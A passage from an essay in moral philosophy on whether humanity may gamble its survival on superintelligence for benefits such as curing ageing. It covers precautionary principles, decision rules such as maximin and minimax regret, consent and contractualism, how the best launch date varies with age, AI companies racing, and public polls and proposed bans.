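That rule is much stricter than the precautionary principles in law and policy. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at the Wingspread Conference went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a dangerous activity. The developers of a superintelligence could hardly meet that burden now, since METR's reviewers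 doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk even in today's models. Bertrand notes that legal precautions are provisional and that officials revise them as knowledge improves, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty about technology's distant effects would never go away.

### Is ending death a rescue or an improvement?

Jonas allowed that a leader may sometimes stake everything that other people have. Tiarsmith cites his example of a statesman who risks the nation's existence by going to war to avert some terrible evil. In the excerpts that Gabriel collects, Jonas says that a leader may stake all of other people's interests for their own sake to avert the greatest evil, but not to bring about the greatest good. The great ventures of technology therefore do not qualify, he argues, because people undertake them to keep improving on what they already have, and in the most ambitious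 cases to create a paradise on earth, rather than to save what exists or remedy what is unbearable.

A cure for ageing is less obviously an improvement of this kind. Jonas doubted in 1972 that it would be a blessing. If people stopped dying, they would also have to stop having children, and the world would lose those who see it for the first time. Children would indeed become rare even if people still died, but much later. In a population of constant size in which nearly everyone lives to about 73, a quarter of people are under 18. If life expectancy were 1,400 years, about one person in 80 would be. Jonas also suspected that people need a fixed limit to make their days count. He admitted to a bias but said he was raising questions rather than passing judgement.

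Jonas's later distinction depends on the choice of baseline. Compared with the ordinary human condition, in which everyone dies, a life of several centuries is an enormous improvement. To a woman of 60 with a failing heart, a treatment that restores her health is a rescue. The same facts fit both descriptions. Smallpox counts against Jonas's baseline, because it was part of the human condition for a very long time, yet few people would call its eradication a mere improvement. I think death from ageing can reasonably count as an evil to be averted.

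The gamble still fails Jonas's test because of the words "for their own sake". In the statesman's war, the people whose lives are at stake are also the people under threat. A gamble on ending ageing would rescue people now alive, but it would also stake the interests of later generations, who don't need anyone to take the risk today. If humanity survives, they may get the same cure later and more safely. So even if death is the greatest evil for the living, averting it does not justify staking everything that later people have.

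A technology that humanity needed to survive would be different. If an asteroid were certain to destroy the Earth and only a dangerous new machine could deflect it, using the machine would be an attempt to save everyone, including people not yet born. Jonas's rule, applied literally, would forbid staking humanity on the machine, but refusing would not protect humanity either.

### When the worst case should decide

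The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited rule in 2006, based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is much more risk-averse than the approach Buchak defends, because it gives the better outcomes no weight. As a general rule it is absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 units and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15.

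Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet conditions adapted from John Rawls:

- people have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they cannot accept;
- these outcomes are realistic possibilities.

The minimum must also be acceptable. Gardiner gives the everyday example of insurance, where a homeowner hardly misses the premium but could not bear to lose the house.

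Expected utility helps explain why the rule is attractive in such cases. Suppose the status quo is worth 39.9 units, success is worth 40 and catastrophe is worth zero. The break-even risk is then 0.25 percent. A person with these values should decline whether the true risk is 1 percent or 50 percent, so not knowing which it is hardly matters. Maximin and expected utility lead to different choices when the possible gain is large.

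### Does the gamble meet these conditions?

Superintelligence plausibly meets the condition about probabilities, since serious estimates of the danger run from below 1 percent to 75 percent or more. By contrast, physicists could use the survival of the stars to put a limit on the risk from the collider at Brookhaven. If research ever made estimates for AI equally reliable, Gardiner's rule would no longer apply, and people would have to go back to calculating.

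The threat also seems realistic enough. The philosopher David Resnik judges a threat's plausibility by scientific considerations, such as whether it fits what people already know and whether it has precedents. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent, but there is a coherent explanation of how it might happen, and a large share of AI researchers take it seriously. Nearly everyone would call that outcome unacceptable.

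The condition about caring little for further gains is much more doubtful. A healthy 30-year-old who expects to see her grandchildren might be content with an ordinary life, and so might anyone who thinks that life is complete at seventy. But a man with two months to live is guaranteed only those two months. The rest of us are in the same position, but with more time left. Such a man may care about little except living longer, and he might not find his minimum acceptable. The hospital patients over 80 who refused to trade away more than a few weeks of life suggest that this attitude is common near the end.

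The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can compensate for them. This reading would make the dying man's wishes irrelevant, but it assumes what the argument was supposed to show. It would also bring back the absolute priority of survival, which has unacceptable results under risk.

Gardiner's defender could say that the choice belongs to humanity as a whole, which will outlast the man. Henry Shue, a philosopher who works on climate change, argues in a similar way. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, explain that Shue turns Rawls's rule for a rational chooser into a moral rule about other people. He argues that it is wrong to expose future generations to a catastrophe that people today could prevent with an acceptable sacrifice. For Shue, rapid action on the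 climate requires a temporary disruption, but permanently refusing a cure for ageing would mean death for many people now alive. A delay would do far less harm, because most people would survive a few years of waiting and later generations would lose almost nothing. Shue's argument therefore supports postponing the gamble much more strongly than renouncing it for ever.

Another difficulty with the guaranteed minimum is that nobody can guarantee it. A society that gives up superintelligence could still die out in a pandemic or a nuclear war. If those are realistic possibilities, extinction is the worst outcome of both options, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

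### A rule based on regret

Some writers prefer minimax regret, another rule that does without probabilities. It measures regret as the gap between each result and the best that any choice would have achieved in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke favour it over maximin because it gives weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that maximin expresses precaution better, because precaution means avoiding the worst case.

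The table applies both rules to the earlier scale, leaving other dangers aside.

| | If the technology is safe | If it is lethal | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Decline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Under maximin, people should decline, because the worst outcome is 10 if they decline and 0 if they go ahead. Under minimax regret, they should go ahead, because they would regret missing 30 units more than losing 10. If the continuation of humanity is worth another 260 units, the greatest regret from going ahead rises to 270 while the greatest regret from declining stays at 30, so they should decline under both rules.

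Minimax regret is less independent of probabilities than it looks. With two options and two possible circumstances, it always leads to the same choice as maximizing expected utility would if the risk were 50 percent. Anyone who thinks the risk is clearly higher or lower than that has no reason to use minimax regret.

### When the precaution is dangerous too

In 2002, the American philosopher Neil Manson raised the best-known objection to strong precautionary principles. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid the remedy, because one can nearly always describe a way the remedy might lead to catastrophe. Such a principle therefore forbids everything, including the remedy it requires.

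It is easy to describe how a ban on superintelligence could itself lead to disaster. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail includes secret military programmes and a worldwide apparatus of control that becomes totalitarian. Joy's proposal to give up dangerous lines of research could also lead to disaster, since that research might have produced the defence against a plague. Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell built on Manson's criticism in 2004, arguing that the Wingspread statement leaves it unclear what counts as a threat and how much precaution is too much.

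One reply is to count only realistic threats, as Gardiner does. This rules out far-fetched stories about a remedy, such as a safety regulation that leads through a long chain of accidents to nuclear war. It does not settle the question here, because some dangers on both sides are realistic. Toby Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, for example, is 1 in 30, which is a third of his estimate for AI but too high to dismiss as far-fetched.

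Daniel Steel gives a more useful answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He says a precaution must be proportionate, which requires two things. First, it must be consistent, meaning that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it cannot also be used to reject it. Second, among consistent precautions, people should prefer those that require less sacrifice.

A permanent worldwide ban, enforced by surveillance of every laboratory, would probably fail the consistency test if a realistic chance of lasting tyranny counts as catastrophic. A pause of a year or two with mutual inspections of large data centres is more likely to pass, as are stronger safety tests before each launch. If every available measure failed, people could demand stronger evidence before treating a threat as grounds for action, and see which measures then passed. Steel's approach avoids the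 paralysis Manson describes, but it requires judging how dangerous each precaution is, so it cannot replace estimating risks.

Steigleder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about climate policy. They think writers are drawn to a catastrophic precautionary principle partly because it seems to let them skip the difficult ethics of risk. The principle works when people can avoid a catastrophe with relatively little sacrifice. But nobody yet knows in enough detail how a world energy system without carbon emissions would work, and some measures for building one carry serious risks of their own. There is also no single decision-maker. An elected government with a strict policy may lose office to one that abandons the policy altogether. The same could just as easily happen to a pause in AI development.

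Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, takes a more moderate position in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because regulation creates risks as well as preventing them. But he supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability people cannot estimate, provided that they also consider the precautions' downsides, including new risks. For superintelligence, this would probably mean spending heavily on safety research and accepting some delay, much as people buy insurance without knowing their exact chance of a fire. It would not justify refusing the technology regardless of what people would lose by doing so. This seems to me a much better guide for a government than Jonas's rule, though it leaves open how many deaths from ageing would be too many to accept for a given gain in safety.

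### The smallest risks

Jonas's rule also seems to forbid trivial risks. Tiarsmith takes him to mean that no improvement in people's lives is worth even the slightest chance of ending humanity. This would rule out the vaccine programme that saves ten million lives and raises the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Tiarsmith observes that we could remove every risk from modern technology only by giving it up. Jonas did not want that, and it would leave humanity helpless against an approaching asteroid.

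The obvious remedy is to allow risks below some limit. Since small risks add up, the limit would have to apply to their total, not to each project. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Suppose human activity may add no more than that. The vaccine programme would use a hundred-millionth of this allowance, and a project with a risk of one in a million would use a hundredth. A superintelligence with a 1 percent risk would use a hundred times the allowance, so this version keeps much of what Jonas wanted without banning vaccines.

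However, a total risk allowance of 1 in 10,000 covers only about a hundred projects that each carry a risk of one in a million. If there are more, somebody must compare their benefits to decide which ones go ahead. Setting the allowance at 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 also requires some view of what people would gain from the extra risk.

By Ord's estimates, the risk from engineered pandemics alone is already more than 300 times such an allowance. Suppose launching a superintelligence carried a 1 percent risk of extinction but would eliminate the pandemic risk, and nothing safer could do so. Launching it would then lower the risk of extinction over the century from 3.3 percent to 1 percent. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival this century would have to choose to launch it.

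## Who may take the risk on behalf of everyone?

A surgeon who is certain that an operation would help a patient still needs the patient's permission. Likewise, a gamble with humanity's survival could be good on balance even if nobody has the right to impose it. Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery, but this operation would involve eight billion patients at once, and they have not been asked for permission.

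### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which the company did the day after the date on the paper. Häggström thinks three differences each give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has: Altman does not know the probability of disaster, he is risking billions of lives instead of four, and he has not asked for permission.

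The example is too easy because the jump saves only five minutes. That may be a fair comparison for a better chatbot, but a cure for ageing is a much larger benefit. If one passenger were bleeding to death and the jump would get her to hospital in time, it might be worth the risk. But the driver would still have to ask the others, and they could say no.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". The name is slightly misleading, because Faust staked his own soul and this risk is to everybody. Aaronson puts his own parameter at 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström says only that his is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If each new model carried a 2 percent risk,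 humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to apply to such decisions. Giving everyone a veto would block almost every large project, but without a veto people cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw no such elections.

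### Would a right against risk forbid driving?

Some philosophers think people have a right not to be put at serious risk without their consent. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, report an example from Petrenko and McArthur. Playing Russian roulette with your own head may be acceptable if you think it is worth it, but playing it with someone else's without their consent is wrong, even if the chance of killing them is one in many millions and however much other people would gain. This argument bases precaution on consent, which Jonas refused to do.

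The usual reply is that such a right would forbid driving, since every driver slightly raises the risk of death for people who never agreed to it. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that if everyone had a veto, you could stop me driving through your town and I could stop you heating your house with coal. The result would be "a society of stalemates". Philosophers widely assume that driving is permissible, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, although few have examined the question closely.

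*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) describes two problems with the compromise of forbidding only risks above some threshold. The first is that people can have a right to object even to a tiny risk. Suppose a man picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger for fun. With six chambers, the risk is one in 600,000, but the stranger still has a right to object. The second is that a threshold for each person ignores how many people are exposed. If a factory owner dumps a chemical in a pond, one neighbour runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm. If he dumps it in a river, a million people each run a one-in-a-million risk, and the chance that somebody will be harmed is nearly two in three. A threshold between these two individual risks would allow him to use the river but not the pond.

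Smith's own solution relies on judging risk by what would normally happen rather than by what is probable. When a toaster burns down the house next door, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, but a revolver that fires when the loaded chamber comes up is working normally. This distinction would not settle the dispute about superintelligence, because Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is the normal result of building one with present methods, while developers think something would have to go wrong for disaster to happen.

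Hansson keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but looks for conditions that override it. A benefit to other people is not enough, because that would allow a factory to poison its neighbours whenever its customers gained more than the neighbours lost. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because a stranger's car journey puts me at risk without benefiting me. But I gain from a system in which we may all drive, and from one in which I live near the factory that makes your goods and you live near the one that makes mine. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, since a society could expose its poorest workers to terrible dangers and still leave them slightly better off than they would be alone. Under his final rule, people may impose a risk on someone only within a fair system of risk-taking from which that person benefits.

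Driving can meet this standard more easily than a launch of superintelligence. A few companies would impose the risk of a launch, and hardly anyone else could impose a comparable risk in return. The danger is also much larger. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, so a launch with a 1 percent risk of extinction would expose the average person to roughly the same risk of death as 70 years of traffic. People can change the rules after a bad year on the roads, but no one could do so after extinction.

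Hansson's rule could still allow the gamble, but only if everyone gained from it and received a fair share of the benefits. That would rule out a cure that only the rich could afford. Whether everyone gains depends on what each person values. A gamble with a 10 percent risk benefits someone whose break-even risk is 97 percent, but not someone who cares enough about humanity's future to have a break-even risk of 5 percent.

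### Justifying the risk to each person

Under contractualism, the theory Finneron-Burns applied to extinction, an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones, a technician, is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so under contractualism you should interrupt the broadcast.

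What counts as a complaint is less clear when nobody knows who will suffer. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that we should judge by each person's prospects before the event. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, puts numbers on one of Frick's cases. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other leaves each child a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of dying and otherwise protects them completely. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's prospects are worth 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. A parent thinking only of her own child would choose the second, and Frick thinks we can justify that choice to every child. But about a thousand children will then die, and each has a far stronger complaint than a child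 with a paralysed leg, so if we judge by outcomes, we should choose the first vaccine.

The same disagreement can arise over a longer life. Suppose everyone has 40 years left and success would raise this to 60. The table compares declining with two gambles.

| Choice | Each person's prospects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 40 years | Everyone lives 40 more years |
| A treatment that kills one person in ten | 54 years | 820 million people die at once and the rest live 60 more years |
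| A launch with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone | 54 years | Everyone lives 60 more years, or everyone dies at once |

Everyone gains 14 years in expectation from either gamble, so both are better than declining when judged by prospects. But the treatment is wrong when judged by outcomes, because each person it kills loses 40 years, while nobody would lose more than 20 by declining. That judgment could reverse if survivors lived much longer. If they lived another 1,400 years, they would each lose 1,360 by declining, and they would have the stronger complaint if every year counted equally.

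The launch is different because either everyone dies or nobody does. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that in cases like this we should discount each complaint by how unlikely the outcome is, even when we judge by outcomes. A 10 percent chance of losing 40 years then counts as four years, and a 90 percent chance of missing 20 extra years counts as 18. This method would permit the launch but forbid the treatment, although the treatment leaves more than seven billion survivors and the launch might leave none. Anyone who thinks humanity's continuation matters in itself will find that hard to accept. The theory doesn't count the loss of future generations because people who never exist cannot complain.

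Curran's own example is a donor who can either save ten dying patients or pay for AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. It would save 50 lives on average, but would almost certainly save nobody. Curran thinks the donor should save the patients. She supports this with the case of a man who sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road. She argues that he must cross to help, despite a tiny risk to his own life, so complaints about tiny risks do not count against a nearly certain death.

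By the same reasoning, healthy people could not refuse dying people a cure that carried a one-in-ten-million risk for everyone. But few would say the man must cross if he had a one-in-ten chance of being killed. The healthy therefore have serious complaints against risks as large as those in Bostrom's tables, and Curran's argument gives no reason to dismiss them.

Rüger rejects Frick's method because it can make ignorance matter too much. In one example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose whether he shoots one dead or disfigures the other 25, which would reduce the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you know that Zeta would be the one to die, under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, you don't know who would die, and every hostage has better prospects if you let the villain kill one of them, so under Frick's method you should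 let him. Rüger finds it absurd that painting the boxes should change the answer. Suikkanen's version of contractualism counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

All these versions are about what we could justify to people, not what they have agreed to. A company might show everyone that the gamble is in their interest and still not have their permission to take it.

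### The old, the young and the poor

A launch would expose everyone to the same risk of dying in a catastrophe, but some people would have better reasons than others to accept it. In an earlier example, the launch risk started at 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, and success brought 1,400 more years of life. Bostrom's formula, with a single death rate for everybody, gave a best wait of 9.4 years. With approximate American death rates for each age, the best wait varies greatly by age.

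| Person | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 28 years | 3% |
| Aged 50 | 15 years | 10% |
| Aged 80 | 2 to 3 years | 38% |
| Terminally ill, with about a year to live | None | 50% |

The 20-year-old would lose about 450 years of expected life if everyone followed the 80-year-old's best date instead of her own. If everyone waited for her date, the 80-year-old would almost certainly die first, losing about 750 expected years. The 80-year-old therefore has more to lose from the other's date, but half of the world's population is under about 31 and only about 2 percent is over 80, so adding up everyone's interests leads to a later date than the old would choose.

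Bostrom thinks people who are sick, poor or unhappy also have more reason to hurry. He concludes that prioritarianism, the view that governments should give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, favours an earlier launch.

The argument depends on who is worse off. An 80-year-old has fewer years left than a child but has already had far more. Bostrom thinks years already lived should not weaken anyone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to favour the younger one just because he has lived less.

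The example is convincing, but both patients would die at the same age without the treatment. A failed launch would kill people at different ages, some at 10 and others at 80. The children it killed would have the shortest lives in any of the possible outcomes, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off should count them. Bostrom identifies the worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence, which leaves those children out. Priority to the worse off therefore favours speed only if we decide who they are before considering what the launch might do to them.

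Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. The gap in average remaining years of life is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says it does not disappear. However, many people in poor countries die of diseases that medicine can already prevent. Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism favours work such as handing out mosquito nets, which gives large and fairly certain benefits to people in great need. Concern for the poor is a reason to do such work first, since it puts nobody else's life at risk. The poor would also need some assurance that the new treatments would reach them.

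No one can infer people's preferences from their death rates. Bostrom accepts that an old woman might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and that people may disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

### Whose caution should count?

Two people with the same prospects may differ in how much risk they are willing to take. Mogensen sets out a rule from Lara Buchak for decisions made on someone else's behalf, which is that you should use the person's own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude within reason. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or you know that your acquaintance likes to take chances.

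For people with 40 years left and a chance of 60, that rule would lower the acceptable risk from 33 percent to about 15. But even a cautious person can sometimes accept a high risk. By the same formula, a man with two months to live could accept a 97 percent risk of immediate death for a chance of 1,400 years, because he has so little to lose. A cautious guardian would accept that gamble for him but decline it for a healthy child.

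People differ in how much risk they would accept, but a single decision has to cover everyone. Suppose the highest risks that three people would accept are 5, 15 and 33 percent, and the actual risk is 10 percent. A majority vote would approve the gamble, and a unanimity rule would reject it. Unanimity protects the most cautious person but also lets that person decide for the other two.

Requiring a large majority would be more reasonable than requiring a bare one, because a failed launch cannot be reversed and would kill those who voted against it along with everyone else. Society can end a delay later, but that won't help the people who die waiting. They too have a complaint if others impose a ban without consulting them. The usual defence is that withholding a dangerous cure is less serious than killing someone who refused to take part. This defence weakens as the risk falls, and would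 be hard to justify to a dying patient if the risk were one in ten million.

### The people who decide now

No vote of this kind has authorised anyone to build a superintelligence. The decisions are made mainly by a few companies, whose leaders know about the danger. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and both he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a public statement about extinction risk from AI in May 2023.

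Häggström suggests four reasons why they continue. They may think someone else will build it anyway, or that humanity will be safer if their company builds it first. They may be overconfident about solving the safety problems in time, and they also face ordinary commercial pressure. He notes that distrust has repeatedly led people to start competing companies. People who distrusted DeepMind helped found OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI later contributed to the founding of Anthropic and xAI.

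A company that believes it is safer than its rivals can mistake a reckless launch for a way to protect humanity. Suppose two companies each put the risk of their own launch at 10 percent and that of the other's at 20. Each will conclude that launching first halves the danger. They cannot both be right, and if this belief makes them hurry, the risk of each launch may rise above 20 percent. A company that sincerely held this view would have good reason to support a rule that stopped both it and its rival. Häggström insists that explaining why companies race does not justify it.

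The leaders' private interests also differ from everyone else's. Bostrom mentions that people who take part directly in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. A catastrophe would kill them like anybody else, but because they would gain more from success, a risk worth taking for them may not be worth taking for others.

Governments have a better claim to act for the public, since they can be voted out and already impose some risks without individual consent, as in wars and vaccination programmes. But the American government answers to only about 4 percent of the world's people. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and binding international agreements soon afterwards.

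### What the public has been asked

Häggström believes a "silent majority", at least in the West, wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. The polls he has in mind support this, within their limits. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. According to *The British public wants stricter AI rules than its government does*, an article by Billy Perrigo in Time, 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 60 percent supported outlawing AI that is "smarter-than-human".

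Another campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who want to wait and people who want to stop for good, and that difference matters a great deal to someone hoping for a cure.

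Both polls were about rules, not about how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for centuries of healthy life, so they cannot confirm Häggström's guess that most would refuse even 1 percent. People can also easily agree that a product should be proven safe when the question leaves out what they would lose by waiting. A better survey would state the benefit, give several levels of risk and include people in poor countries, who may have more to gain. The existing results are still strong evidence that the companies do not have the public's consent in these two countries.

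The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, with signatories including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". The second condition would require public consent even if the safety problem were solved. The statement does not specify whose support would be enough or how to measure it.

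In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the magazine Reason. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

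Such a law would give American voters some say, but it would not bind developers elsewhere. A treaty between the United States and China would cover the countries with the strongest models, which together have about a fifth of the world's population. People in other countries would be safer if the two governments agreed to stop. If the two agreed to go ahead, they would still be taking the risk for more than six billion people who had no vote in either country.
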